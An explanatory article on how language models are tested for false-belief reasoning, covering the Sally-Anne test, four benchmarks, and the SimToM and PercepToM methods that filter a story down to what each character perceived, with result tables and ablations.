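# Detecting false beliefs with language models by isolating what each agent perceived

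## False beliefs and the stories used to test them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and other mental states to others and to reason from them. People use it to predict what a friend will do, or to notice that someone has missed a piece of news. To test for it in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, researchers mostly borrow a method from child psychology. They give the model a short story in which one character misses an event, then ask what that character believes.

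In the best-known story, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the ball to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look for the ball in the basket, because she last saw it there and nobody has told her otherwise. A reader who says she will look in the box has made a reality error, giving the actual state of the world in place of Sally's belief. A language model can easily make this error because it receives the whole text, including what happened while Sally was out. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, call a model in this position an omniscient observer.

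A false-belief question, like the one about Sally, asks about an agent whose belief no longer matches the facts because the agent missed a change. If Sally watches from the doorway as Anne moves the ball, the same words make a true-belief question, which serves as the control, and the right answer is the box. Testers need both versions because a system can get every true-belief question right by always naming the ball's current place, or every false-belief question right by always naming its first place, without considering Sally.

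The order of a belief question is the number of minds nested in it. "Where does Sally think the ball is?" is first-order, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the ball is?" is second-order. A question of fact is zeroth-order. Questions of different orders can have different answers. Suppose Sally watches the move through a window and Anne does not notice. Sally now thinks the ball is in the box, while Anne still thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket.

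Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the test in 1983 with children aged three to nine. According to their abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories they saw, against 57 percent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 percent of the oldest group. Forgetting explains little of this, because when four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases. Sally and Anne come from a 1985 study of autistic children by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith.

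### From seeing to knowing

Answering the question about Sally takes two steps. The first is to determine whether she saw Anne move the ball, and the second is to infer where she thinks it is, given that she did not. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, call the first step perception inference and the second perception-to-belief inference. Perception inference means listing each event's perceivers, the agents who saw or heard it. The second step depends on a principle that developmental psychologists phrase as "seeing leads to knowing".

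Children grasp that principle early. In a typical "see-know" task, a child hears about people who have or have not looked inside an opaque box and says which of them know what it contains. *Impaired performance on see-know tasks in autism* credits the approach to Wimmer, Hogrefe and Perner in 1988 and says children pass at around age three. A version in *Cognitive neuroscience of autism* (2000) uses two dolls, one of which touches the box while the other looks in.

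Yet children can understand that seeing leads to knowing and still fail the false-belief test. According to *Discrimination of False Response from Object Reality in False Belief Test*, two- and three-year-olds who understand this principle often answer with the object's real location. One suggested reason is that they find the sight of the ball going into the box more reliable than the doll's belief. Children also do better when the real object is absent, so that reality stands out less. Language models that fail the test may do so for different reasons.

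Researchers also disagree about what passing the test shows. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes the perceptual access reasoning hypothesis, under which a child can pass by using a simpler rule. The child assumes that anyone who saw the move knows where the object is and will search correctly, while anyone who missed it doesn't know and will search in the wrong place. With two containers, the only wrong place is the basket, so the rule gives the right answer without considering what Sally believes. A third container would add another wrong place, and the rule could no longer single out the basket. Language models could also pass two-container stories by using this rule. That possibility matters much more for claiming that a model represents beliefs than for getting correct answers from it.

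### Four benchmarks

Most of the experiments on language models use one of four benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with agreed answers. The benchmarks' chance levels and scoring rules differ so much that a percentage means little unless the benchmark is named.

**ToMi**, which Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel published in 2019, is the closest to the Sally-Anne test. A script generates the stories by filling a template with names, rooms, objects and containers, and the reader has to assume that everyone in a room sees everything that happens there. Each story has about nine lines, two or three characters and two containers. The belief questions are first- and second-order, each in a true-belief and a false-belief version.

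Some second-order questions in the original items were labeled with the wrong answer, and some stories did not make clear where a container was. Later researchers corrected the labels and added sentences saying where the containers were. The original items also had no answer options. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that models would reply with something like "the front yard" when both containers were in the front yard, so they added the two containers as options, which makes chance accuracy 50 percent. Le and colleagues had proposed joint accuracy, which counts a story as correct only if the model answers every question about it correctly. Jung and colleagues dropped this measure because many of the corrected stories lack some of the question types. They instead report the share of individual questions answered correctly.

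**BigToM** has more natural stories. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) builds them from a causal template with slots for the agent's situation, desire, perception and belief, an event that changes the world, and whether the agent perceives that event. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, wrote a sentence for each slot. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. If the story says that Noor sees the swap, the item tests a true belief. Changing only that sentence, so that she doesn't see it, makes the item test a false belief. The team drew 25 conditions from each of 200 filled templates, for a total of 5,000 items.

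Some items ask what the agent believes and some ask what the agent will do. A harder group, called "backward belief", gives only the agent's action and does not reveal whether the agent saw the event. People scored only 82 percent on the true-belief version of these items and 72 percent on the false-belief version. Wilf and colleagues left these items out to keep their set close to ToMi's. The items would not suit a method that starts from who perceived what very well, because the story does not give that information.

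Every BigToM item has two options, so chance is again 50 percent. But Gandhi and colleagues credit a false-belief answer only if the model also gets the true-belief twin right. Otherwise, a model that missed the swap would appear to understand what Noor believes. Random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time under that rule. Wilf and colleagues instead report plain averages over question types, so BigToM scores from the two papers may not be comparable. GPT-4 also generated the items, which could bias the results when it is the model being tested. Gandhi and colleagues checked this with a second set of items generated by Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, and GPT-4 scored about as well on those.

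**Hi-ToM** (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on beliefs up to the fourth order. In its stories, five agents enter a room, move an object or leave it in place, and exit one at a time, over one to three chapters. In half of the stories, agents also make deceptive claims about the object's location, publicly or privately. Each story comes with a list of assumptions: agents witness everything until they leave, they tend to lie, and a listener tends to trust a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. To answer correctly, a model must work out what each agent heard and whether the agent would have believed it.

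Each story has five questions, from zeroth to fourth order. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes that each question has 15 answer choices, so chance is about 6.7 percent. Comparing models with that figure makes them look somewhat better than they are. In the sample item that He and colleagues print, only three of the 15 containers appear in the story, and a model that picked among those three at random would be right a third of the time.

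He and colleagues report standard accuracy and their own joint accuracy, which counts an answer only if the model also answered all the lower-order questions about that story correctly. They had reason to want the stricter measure, because GPT-4 gave the same answer to the first-order and second-order questions 72.4 percent of the time, while the correct answers were the same only 30.9 percent of the time. GPT-4 probably got some second-order questions right only because its first-order answer happened to be correct for them.

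**FANToM** replaces narration with talk. Kim and colleagues objected that narrators tend to give the answer away, for instance by stating outright that a character did not see something and so does not know it. Their 256 conversations contain no such hints. People leave, the others go on talking, and the absentees return. Kailey goes to get a coffee, for example, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. What breed would Kailey think the dog is? The correct answer is that she doesn't know. Researchers file such items under false belief, though Kailey's trouble is ignorance: she holds no mistaken view about the breed. (In other items the absentee gets filled in on returning, and these serve as true-belief cases.)

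For each piece of information that someone missed, Kim and colleagues ask six types of question:

- what the absent character believes, in the model's own words;
- the same question with two options, one of them containing the information the character missed (chance 50 percent);
- a list of everyone who could answer the factual question, here the one about the breed;
- a list of everyone who knows the information, once the question has stated it;
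- yes-or-no versions of both lists, character by character.

A list counts as correct only if it names exactly the characters who know the information. Models can receive either the part of the conversation around a character's absence or the full conversation, and they do worse with the full one. Jung and colleagues later labeled who perceived each piece of information in FANToM and ToMi.

### Why FANToM scores look so low

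A model gets credit on FANToM's headline score only when it correctly answers every type of question about a piece of information. Kim and colleagues call the version with six question types ALL\*. The five-type version, ALL, leaves out the free-form question, and Jung and colleagues write it as set:ALL.

Scores are much lower when a model must answer every question in a set correctly. If a model got each of five questions right 90 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete only 59 percent of the sets. With three characters in the conversation, each list and each round of yes-or-no questions requires three binary decisions, so a full set contains twelve of these plus the choice between two beliefs. Random guessing would get a full set right about once in 8,000 attempts.

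In 2023, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning answered about two thirds of the belief questions on FANToM's short conversations correctly. It got both formats of the "who could answer" question right in 40.2 percent of cases and both formats of the "who knows this" question right in 57.7 percent. Its ALL score was 26.6, against 87.5 for human volunteers. If its errors had been independent, the score would have been nearer 15, so its mistakes seem to cluster in the same sets. One would expect this if a single misjudgement about who was present spoils several answers. A smaller model that Kim and colleagues trained on FANToM reached human scores on individual question types but only 53.7 on ALL.

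Scores can be compared only within one benchmark and under one scoring rule. A FANToM set:ALL score of 40 and a ToMi accuracy of 80 are not on the same scale, and a ten-point gain on one is not equivalent to a ten-point gain on the other.

### Step-by-step reasoning as the baseline

New methods are usually compared with chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to reason step by step before it answers. The instruction can be as short as "Let's think step by step." It takes almost no effort to add and helps on many other reasoning tasks, so there is little reason to use a framework that cannot beat it.

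Chain-of-thought prompting had an erratic effect on false-belief questions in 2023. Wilf and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 25.5 percent of ToMi's false-belief questions right when it answered directly and 74.25 percent with chain of thought. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model, chain of thought cut the score from 67.25 percent to 34. Guessing between the two options would score about 50 percent, so the scores of 25.5 and 34 suggest that the models tended to choose the container where the object actually was. On FANToM, chain of thought made models less likely to wrongly name people who did not know something, but most models also left out more of the people who did.

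These scores are out of date. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models and found that average scores on the kinds of task in earlier benchmarks now cluster between 90 and 100 percent, which is one reason researchers have been writing newer tests. But the 2023 failures explain why people looked for a remedy beyond chain-of-thought prompting. That method leaves the whole story in front of the model, and Wilf and colleagues observed that the reasoning often still arrives at the true state of affairs instead of the agent's belief. Filtering removes the events that an agent did not perceive before the model is asked the question, and the part of the story that remains is the agent's perceived context. Without the sentence about Anne moving the ball, the story leaves the ball in the basket, so a model that only reports the ball's location will answer correctly about Sally.

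## Asking the model to filter the story before it answers

The simplest way to filter a story is to ask the language model to do it. Wilf and colleagues used this idea in a method called SimToM, short for "simulated theory of mind", which they posted in November 2023 and presented at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in August 2024. SimToM sends two prompts, one after the other, to the same model. The model needs no extra training, and no outside program keeps track of who believes what.

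### The two prompts

The first prompt contains the whole story and asks which events a particular character knows about. The model replies with a shortened story. The second prompt contains this shortened story instead of the original, followed by the question. In their versions, Wilf and colleagues also included a line in the second prompt that casts the model as the character ("You are Sally"). Simple code finds the character's name beforehand, since it is always the first word of a BigToM story and the third word of a ToMi question.

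Wilf and colleagues explain the method with a story about a latte. A woman in green fills a cup with steamed whole milk. A man in purple replaces it with oat milk without her seeing. She then adds cinnamon, which he doesn't see, and both watch the customer receive the drink. The question is whether the woman believes the customer got whole milk with cinnamon or oat milk with cinnamon.

The woman believes she served whole milk with cinnamon. A model that reasons step by step about the full story will often choose oat milk, because that is what the customer is actually drinking. With SimToM, the first prompt should produce a story in which the woman pours whole milk, adds cinnamon and serves the drink. That story mentions only one kind of milk, so the model can answer the second prompt by reporting what is in the cup.

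The right filter depends on the character. For a question about the man, the model would have to keep the oat milk and drop the cinnamon, and the right answer would be a plain oat milk latte. This makes filtering different from discarding irrelevant text, which others had already used to help models reason. The swap is the most relevant event in the story for anyone who wants to know what the customer drank, but the model has to drop it when the question is about the woman, because she doesn't know about it.

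The prompts in the experiments were more specific than "which events does she know about?" For ToMi, Wilf and colleagues added rules about what characters know when they enter and leave rooms. For BigToM, they told the model to check whether, in the last sentence, the character notices the unexpected change. If so, the model should repeat the whole story. If not, it should output only the sentences before the change.

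The BigToM instruction is cruder than the latte example suggests. A model that followed it literally would cut the cinnamon from the latte story as well as the oat milk, because the woman adds the cinnamon after the swap. The instruction works on BigToM because those stories end soon after the change, leaving little for the character to learn. A story with several events after the change would need a different prompt.

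### What the method takes from Simulation Theory

The name refers to Simulation Theory, one of the main accounts of how people understand each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), its central claim is that people use their own minds as models of other minds. To predict an opponent's next move, a chess player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses her own decision-making to choose a move, and attributes that choice to the opponent. According to the main rival, Theory-Theory, people instead apply a body of mostly unspoken knowledge about minds, including a "law of sight" that someone looking at an object in good conditions will normally see it.

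Simulation Theory offers an explanation for why people tend to assume that others know what they know. To simulate another person, you have to "quarantine" any beliefs of yours that the person doesn't share. That takes effort, and when it fails, your own beliefs get into the answer. Language models' reality errors look much the same, whatever their cause. SimToM addresses this by deleting the text that the model would otherwise have to ignore.

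SimToM's second prompt comes closest to a proposal by the philosopher Robert Gordon, who suggests that we settle whether someone believes something by imagining being that person and then asking whether it is true. In the filtered latte story, a question about the woman's belief has the same answer as a question about the cup. Infants react to other people's false beliefs years before they can pass the Sally-Anne test. Alvin Goldman and a co-author similarly suggested that an infant does this by imagining the world from the other person's point of view, without judging what that person believes. A model could answer the second prompt in the same way.

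The method follows the theory only loosely in other respects. The theory says that people simulate desires and goals as well as beliefs, whereas SimToM only removes sentences. A model that applies rules about rooms to decide which sentences to remove seems closer to Theory-Theory. Wilf and colleagues don't take a side between the two theories. They cite the philosopher Jane Heal's view that the mechanism doesn't matter as long as it produces similar mental states, and they take this to leave room for artificial versions. High scores for SimToM would not show that either people or models understand others by simulation.

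Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, kept the perspective-taking but dropped the filtering. They left the whole text in the prompt and made models begin their answers with "Let's put ourselves in A's shoes", where A is the character's name. They argue that SimToM's filter only suits stories in which the world changes, so they tested their method on two benchmarks without such changes. On one of them, a set of conversations called ToMATO, the small version of Meta's Llama 3 model rose from 54.9 to 67.5 percent on first-order questions. It reached 64.0 percent when its answers began with "Let's think step-by-step" instead. The large version gained less, rising from 81.4 to 83.1 percent.

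OpenAI's models do not let users fix the start of an answer, so Shinoda and colleagues could only add the sentence to the prompt for those models. GPT-3.5 scored 59.3 percent with it and 60.5 percent without it. Wilf and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 when they tested the parts of SimToM separately. The two teams used different benchmarks, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that the "You are Sally" line contributes little to SimToM's gains.

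### Results on the models of 2023

Wilf and colleagues tested four models on 800 questions from BigToM and 1,000 from ToMi. The table shows the models' scores on the false-belief questions, in percent. The BigToM scores are averages over questions about what the character believes and what they will do, and the ToMi scores are averages over first- and second-order questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | SimToM |
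|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | BigToM | 41.0 | 56.25 | 70.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | ToMi | 67.25 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4 | BigToM | 89.0 | 93.25 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4 | ToMi | 25.5 | 74.25 | 87.75 |
| Llama 2 13B | BigToM | 41.25 | 52.25 | 61.75 |
| Llama 2 13B | ToMi | 39.25 | 16.5 | 35.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | BigToM | 47.5 | 31.5 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | ToMi | 28.25 | 24.0 | 40.0 |

SimToM beat direct answering in seven of the eight rows and chain of thought in seven. The gains over all question types were smaller, partly because GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model did worse on some true-belief questions with SimToM than without it. The two Llama models often declined to choose an option, which can lower a score below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Wilf and colleagues added lines to the Llama prompts forbidding the model to reply that it lacked information.

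Some of the averages combine very different results. On BigToM, GPT-3.5 rose from 12.5 to 63 percent on questions about what the character will do, but only from 69.5 to 78 percent on questions about what the character believes. On ToMi, GPT-4 got 2 percent of the first-order false-belief questions right when it answered directly, so it named the wrong container almost every time. It reached 63 percent with chain of thought and 95 percent with SimToM. On second-order questions, chain of thought did better than SimToM, with 85.5 percent against 80.5.

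On BigToM, GPT-4 scored 1.25 points lower with SimToM than with chain of thought, a difference of five questions out of 400. Its chain-of-thought score was already above 93 percent, which left little room for improvement. Even in 2023, then, the benefit of filtering depended on how badly a model did without it.

The table's most striking comparison, GPT-3.5's 81 percent on ToMi with SimToM against 34 percent with chain of thought, exaggerates what SimToM adds. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, reran both methods with the same prompts and averaged four runs. Their SimToM scores nearly match the originals, at 81.0 percent on ToMi and 70.4 on BigToM, but chain of thought reached 55.3 percent on ToMi, cutting the gap from 47 points to about 26. The rules in the ToMi prompt account for some of the remaining gap, since chain of thought does much better when it gets them too. Direct answering beat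 chain of thought in both papers, and SimToM led direct answering by 14 points in the original and 16 in the rerun.

### What the ablations rule out

SimToM differs from an ordinary prompt in several ways at once. The model handles the story in two steps, it writes something before answering, and the second step leaves out part of the text. To find out which of these matters, Wilf and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method. They ran all of them on GPT-3.5. These are the false-belief scores, in percent:

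| Version | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| SimToM | 81.0 | 70.5 |
| Both steps in one prompt | 58.75 | 50.75 |
| Two prompts, generic reasoning first | 31.75 | 37.25 |
| SimToM with worked examples of filtering | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| SimToM with human-filtered stories | 96 | 96 |

When a single prompt covered both steps, the model had to list the events that the character knows about, imagine being the character, and answer from its own list while ignoring the original story. On ToMi this was worse than answering directly, so writing out a filtered story before answering isn't enough. Wilf and colleagues conclude that filtering and answering need separate prompts. They report that models given a single prompt often answer with the actual state of the world.

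The BigToM scores do not fit that explanation very well. A model that always gave the actual state of the world would get nearly all the true-belief questions right, but GPT-3.5 got only 58.75 percent of them in this version, compared with 95.5 percent with chain of thought. It scored near chance on both true-belief and false-belief questions, which looks more like confusion, perhaps because the prompt was long and required two things in a fixed format.

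This result is also hard to interpret because SimToM differs from the one-prompt version in two ways. It answers in a separate prompt, and that prompt leaves out the events the agent did not perceive. Either difference could explain why SimToM does better. Telling them apart would require a two-prompt version whose second prompt includes both the filtered story and the full one. Wilf and colleagues did not report such a test.

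One variant used two prompts with generic reasoning. The first asked GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, and the second asked it to answer the question using that reasoning. If SimToM worked only because it splits the task in two, this variant should have worked as well. It scored far below SimToM on both benchmarks, and also below ordinary chain of thought.

Two other methods that use more computation also failed to help on ToMi. Self-consistency, which has the model produce several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer, scored 33.5 percent. Tree of Thoughts, which has the model explore and vote on alternative lines of reasoning, scored 25.75 percent. Wilf and colleagues suspect that its voting procedure, designed for creative writing, suits this task badly. The self-consistency result is harder to excuse, because if most chains end with the object's real location, voting will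 only make that answer more consistent.

Next, Wilf and colleagues added examples of correctly filtered stories to the first prompt. In one of them, William enters a dining room after Lily and leaves again. Abigail then enters and leaves the cellar, and William comes back in time to see Lily move an object to a suitcase. The correct list of events for William leaves out Lily's arrival and everything in the cellar but includes the move.

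With examples of filtering, GPT-3.5 gained 4.5 points on ToMi and 20 on BigToM. The examples show how to filter the story, not how to answer the question, so the gain presumably came from better filtered stories. GPT-3.5 could evidently filter better than it did with instructions alone. GPT-4 also improved, to 91.5 percent on ToMi and 96.25 percent on BigToM.

The examples alone may not explain the large gain on BigToM, because the new prompt also told the model to find the sentence describing the change, decide whether the character learns of it, and only then edit the story. The examples also came from the same kinds of story as the test questions. Using SimToM on other texts would require new examples, and the gain might be smaller.

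### Why the remaining errors point to the filter

When SimToM gives a wrong answer, the model may have filtered the story badly, or it may have filtered it well and then misread the result. Researchers can separate these errors by giving the model a correctly filtered story and measuring only how well it answers. They call such correct inputs oracle labels.

For SimToM, the oracle labels were stories filtered by people. Wilf and colleagues paid four annotators to filter the stories, using the same instructions that GPT-3.5 had received in the first prompt. The annotators could delete parts of the story but not add anything, and they did not see the question or the answer options. An annotator who knew the question might have kept only the sentence containing the answer. GPT-3.5 then answered 100 questions of each type from the human-filtered stories.

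With the annotators' filtered stories, the model got 4 percent of the false-belief questions wrong on each benchmark, compared with 19 percent on ToMi and 29.5 percent on BigToM when it used its own. Replacing only the filter removed about four fifths of the errors on ToMi and six sevenths on BigToM. The answering step can have caused at most a small share of the original errors, and some of the remaining 4 percent may be the annotators' mistakes.

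GPT-3.5's 96 percent is about what one would expect, because answering from a correctly filtered story takes little more than reading comprehension. The result shows that almost all of the difficulty in these questions lies in deciding what to remove, not that GPT-3.5 could reason about beliefs.

The result also applies only to false-belief questions. Across all ToMi question types, GPT-3.5 scored just 82 percent with human-filtered stories. Wilf and colleagues attribute the shortfall to questions that don't test this kind of perspective-taking, including true-belief, fact and memory questions. But GPT-3.5 answered all the fact and memory questions correctly when it filtered the stories itself, so the true-belief questions are the more likely cause.

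Jeon and Lee checked the filter more directly by reading the stories that GPT-3.5 had filtered for 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. The model had kept an event that the character didn't know about for 18 percent of the questions, and had dropped an event that the character did know about for 30 percent. With only 50 questions, those percentages could easily be off by ten points. Still, at least 15 of the filtered stories contained a mistake, while SimToM gets only about a fifth of such questions wrong, so some of the mistakes must have been harmless, such as dropping an arrival that has no bearing on where the object is.

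In two of the cases that Jeon and Lee print, the filtering did harm. In a BigToM story, a baker named Amaury takes a jar of raisins from the pantry, and his assistant accidentally swaps it for a jar of sultanas. In the last sentence, Amaury does not notice the swap. GPT-3.5 kept the swap but deleted that sentence. This made the second prompt worse than the original story, because it removed the only clue that Amaury was unaware of the swap. The model answered that Amaury believes the jar contains sultanas.

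The other case is from ToMi. Liam enters a front yard where there is a radish in a crate, then leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. GPT-3.5 reduced this to Liam entering and leaving the yard. The filtered story didn't mention the radish, so the model had to guess between "crate" and "bottle", and it chose the bottle. A model that has the full story can't make this kind of mistake, and a wrong answer produced this way is a guess that only looks like a reality error.

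If the filter is the weak point, more careful reasoning in the second step should make little difference. Jeon and Lee tested this by adding chain-of-thought prompting to SimToM's second prompt. GPT-3.5's false-belief score barely changed on ToMi, from 81.0 to 81.5 percent, and rose from 70.4 to 74.2 percent on BigToM.

Adding step-by-step reasoning to the second prompt had a much larger effect on FANToM's conversations, where it raised SimToM's accuracy on false-belief questions from 27.0 to 52.8 percent. Chain of thought on the unfiltered conversations got 49.1 percent. GPT-3.5 clearly had trouble both filtering the conversations and answering from the filtered versions, so the 96 percent accuracy on human-filtered short narratives probably doesn't carry over to dialogue.

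## Labelling who perceived each event and extracting by rule

When SimToM fails, it is usually because the model edited the story badly. Jung and colleagues designed PercepToM so that the model does no editing. They presented it in November 2024 at EMNLP, another computational linguistics conference. The model labels who perceived each sentence, a short program uses those labels to cut the story down, and the model answers from what is left.

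### The three steps

The first prompt contains the story and an instruction to list who perceived what each sentence describes. The model returns JSON, a format that programs can read, with a list of names for each sentence. The prompt leaves out the question, so the labels can't depend on whose belief the question is about.

In the second step, the program keeps only the sentences whose lists contain the name of the character in the question. In the third, the model receives these sentences, under a line introducing them as the past scenes that the character knows about, and answers the question.

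One set of labels serves every character in the story, whereas SimToM has to filter the story again for each character. Mistakes are also easier to trace than with SimToM, because any sentence wrongly included in the filtered story was labelled incorrectly.

Jung and colleagues justify the third step by a "principle of rational belief", under which characters believe what they have perceived. If the labels are right, the model and the character then have the same information, and a false-belief question becomes as easy as a true-belief one. The principle doesn't cover a character who forgets something, works something out or hears a lie, but ToMi's stories contain no such cases.

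### Ella, Lucas and the boots

One ToMi story involves three people, a cellar and a porch. The question is where Lucas will look for the boots. The table shows the labels that Jung and colleagues give as the model's output, and what the program does with each sentence. The story's sentences are quoted with ToMi's original grammar.

| Sentence | Perceivers, according to the model | Kept for Lucas? |
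|---|---|---|
| Ella likes the suit. | Ella | No |
| Ella entered the cellar. | Ella | No |
| Lucas entered the cellar. | Ella, Lucas | Yes |
| Benjamin entered the porch. | Benjamin | No |
| The boots is in the cupboard. | Ella, Lucas | Yes |
| The cupboard is in the cellar. | Ella, Lucas | Yes |
| Lucas exited the cellar. | Lucas | Yes |
| Benjamin exited the porch. | Benjamin | No |
| Ella likes the sweatshirt. | Ella | No |
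| Lucas entered the porch. | Lucas | Yes |
| Ella moved the boots to the pantry. | Ella | No |
| The pantry is in the cellar. | Ella | No |

Five of the twelve sentences remain. In the shortened story, Lucas enters the cellar, the boots are in the cupboard there, and he leaves for the porch. This version doesn't mention the pantry, so the model is very unlikely to give any answer except the correct one, the cupboard in the cellar.

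The label for Lucas's exit is wrong because it omits Ella, who was still in the cellar when he left. This makes no difference for a question about Lucas, since the program only searches for his name. But it could lead to a wrong answer about where Ella thinks Lucas will look. Ella's perceived context would show Lucas coming into the cellar and never leaving, so he would seem to have watched her move the boots. The model would probably answer "the pantry", even though Ella knows he missed the move.

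### What the prompt tells the model to assume

Jung and colleagues tell the model to assume that characters perceive everything that happens in their location and nothing that happens elsewhere, and to count whoever performs an action as a perceiver of it. For FANToM's conversations, they tell it that people hear every utterance while they are taking part and none while they are absent, and that speakers hear their own utterances. Each prompt also includes one labelled example from outside the benchmark. In the ToMi example, Noah leaves a living room and both he and Emma perceive it, so the model that left Ella off the list for Lucas's exit had been given an example of the same case.

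Under these assumptions, labelling mostly means tracking where each character is. This works well for ToMi and FANToM, where presence determines what a character knows, but poorly for BigToM, whose characters often miss things that happen nearby. For example, if the baker Amaury was in the pantry when his assistant swapped the jars, the prompt's rule would label him as perceiving the swap even though he didn't notice it.

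The assumptions also complicate the comparison with simpler prompts. Jung and colleagues' direct prompt contains the story and the question, and their chain-of-thought prompt adds only "Let's think step by step." Neither includes the assumptions about what characters can see, so some of PercepToM's advantage may come from stating them rather than from labelling or filtering.

### How Jung and colleagues made the correct labels

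To measure how well models label, Jung and colleagues needed correct labels to compare with. They made two sets, Percept-ToMi and Percept-FANToM.

Percept-ToMi has 600 questions, 150 for each combination of first or second order with true or false belief. SymbolicToM, an earlier program that tracks who witnessed what in ToMi's templated stories, produced the first draft of the labels. Jung and colleagues then read 50 samples and found two kinds of error:

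- The program credited bystanders with knowing a character's private opinions. For "Olivia loves the skirt" it listed James and Lily as well as Olivia.
- It listed nobody for sentences like "The slacks is in the pantry" when only the next sentence gave the pantry's room. Jung and colleagues copied the perceivers from that next sentence.

They corrected both kinds of error throughout the data. Reading 50 samples would very probably reveal an error that occurs in one in twenty stories, but could easily miss a rarer one.

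Percept-FANToM covers 220 short conversations, all of FANToM's except a few that didn't fit the labelling format. People only had to mark when each character joined and left, and a program then listed that character as a perceiver of every utterance in between. Two of the researchers agreed on criteria, and one of them marked each conversation. Their marks matched on all 20 conversations they compared.

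The criteria settle borderline cases by convention. A character joins when they first speak, even if those words suggest they were already listening from the doorway. A character who says goodbye hears the whole farewell utterance, even if the speaker turns to someone else halfway through. These conventions make the labels consistent, but a model that labelled a borderline case differently would be marked wrong even though it had not misunderstood the conversation.

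### How well models label

Jung and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. A model gets a sentence right only if it lists exactly the right perceivers, and its score for a story is the share of sentences it gets right. Average accuracy across the eight models was 78.1 percent on ToMi and 92.6 percent on FANToM.

Two weak models lower the ToMi average. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled only 22.8 percent of the sentences correctly in true-belief stories and 58.5 percent in false-belief stories, and Gemini 1.0 Pro labelled 42.5 and 73.3 percent correctly. The other six models averaged about 88 percent, and each model's scores for the two kinds of story differed by less than ten points. On FANToM, no model's two scores differed by more than 1.4 points.

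Models label who perceived each event about as accurately when a character holds a false belief as when the belief is true, but they answer questions about false beliefs less accurately. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled 88.6 percent of sentences correctly in both kinds of ToMi story, but when asked the belief questions directly, it answered 89.4 percent correctly for true beliefs and 27.7 percent for false ones. Across the eight models, Jung and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between labelling accuracy and accuracy on the belief questions, although eight models are too few to reveal a moderate one.

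The FANToM average is less impressive than it looks because the perceivers change only when someone joins or leaves, so a model can get long stretches of a conversation right by repeating the same names. The mistakes that matter come at these changes, but models also make small ones elsewhere. In one conversation, Gianna leaves to change her clothes, and Sara says goodbye to her. The model listed only Sara and Gianna as hearing this, although Javier was there too. It seems to have listed the person Sara was addressing instead of everyone within earshot.

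Average accuracy per sentence also doesn't show how many filtered stories will be usable. If a model labels 95 percent of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, it will label all twelve sentences of the boots story correctly only 54 percent of the time. But most wrong labels don't lead to wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo's labelling accuracy on ToMi's false-belief stories was 95 percent, and with PercepToM it answered every question correctly.

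### Results on false-belief questions

Jung and colleagues ran PercepToM on only five of the eight models, leaving out GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro because they were the weakest at labelling. The results therefore cover only models that can already do the method's first step.

They compared it with direct answering, chain of thought and System 2 Attention, a method from Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*. System 2 Attention also has two steps. The model first rewrites its input to leave out irrelevant parts that could harm the answer, then answers from the rewritten version. Unlike SimToM and PercepToM, it keeps whatever is relevant to the question, whether or not the character perceived it.

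The table gives the false-belief scores in percent. The ToMi scores count single questions, and the FANToM scores are set:ALL, which counts whole sets.

| Model | Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | System 2 Attention | PercepToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | ToMi | 78.0 | 93.0 | 72.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | ToMi | 90.4 | 98.7 | 93.3 | 91.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | ToMi | 27.7 | 88.0 | 35.4 | 93.7 |
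| Llama 3 70B | ToMi | 80.3 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 74.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | ToMi | 59.7 | 63.0 | 35.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | FANToM | 1.7 | 7.9 | 1.9 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | FANToM | 1.7 | 24.1 | 0.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | FANToM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | FANToM | 0.6 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | FANToM | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

On ToMi, PercepToM was the best method for three of the five models. Its gains over direct answering could be very large. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, rose from 27.7 to 93.7 percent. Its lead over chain of thought was much smaller, with an average of 91.2 percent over the five models against 86.5, and came entirely from Mixtral. Over the other four models, chain of thought averaged 92.4 percent and PercepToM 89.9.

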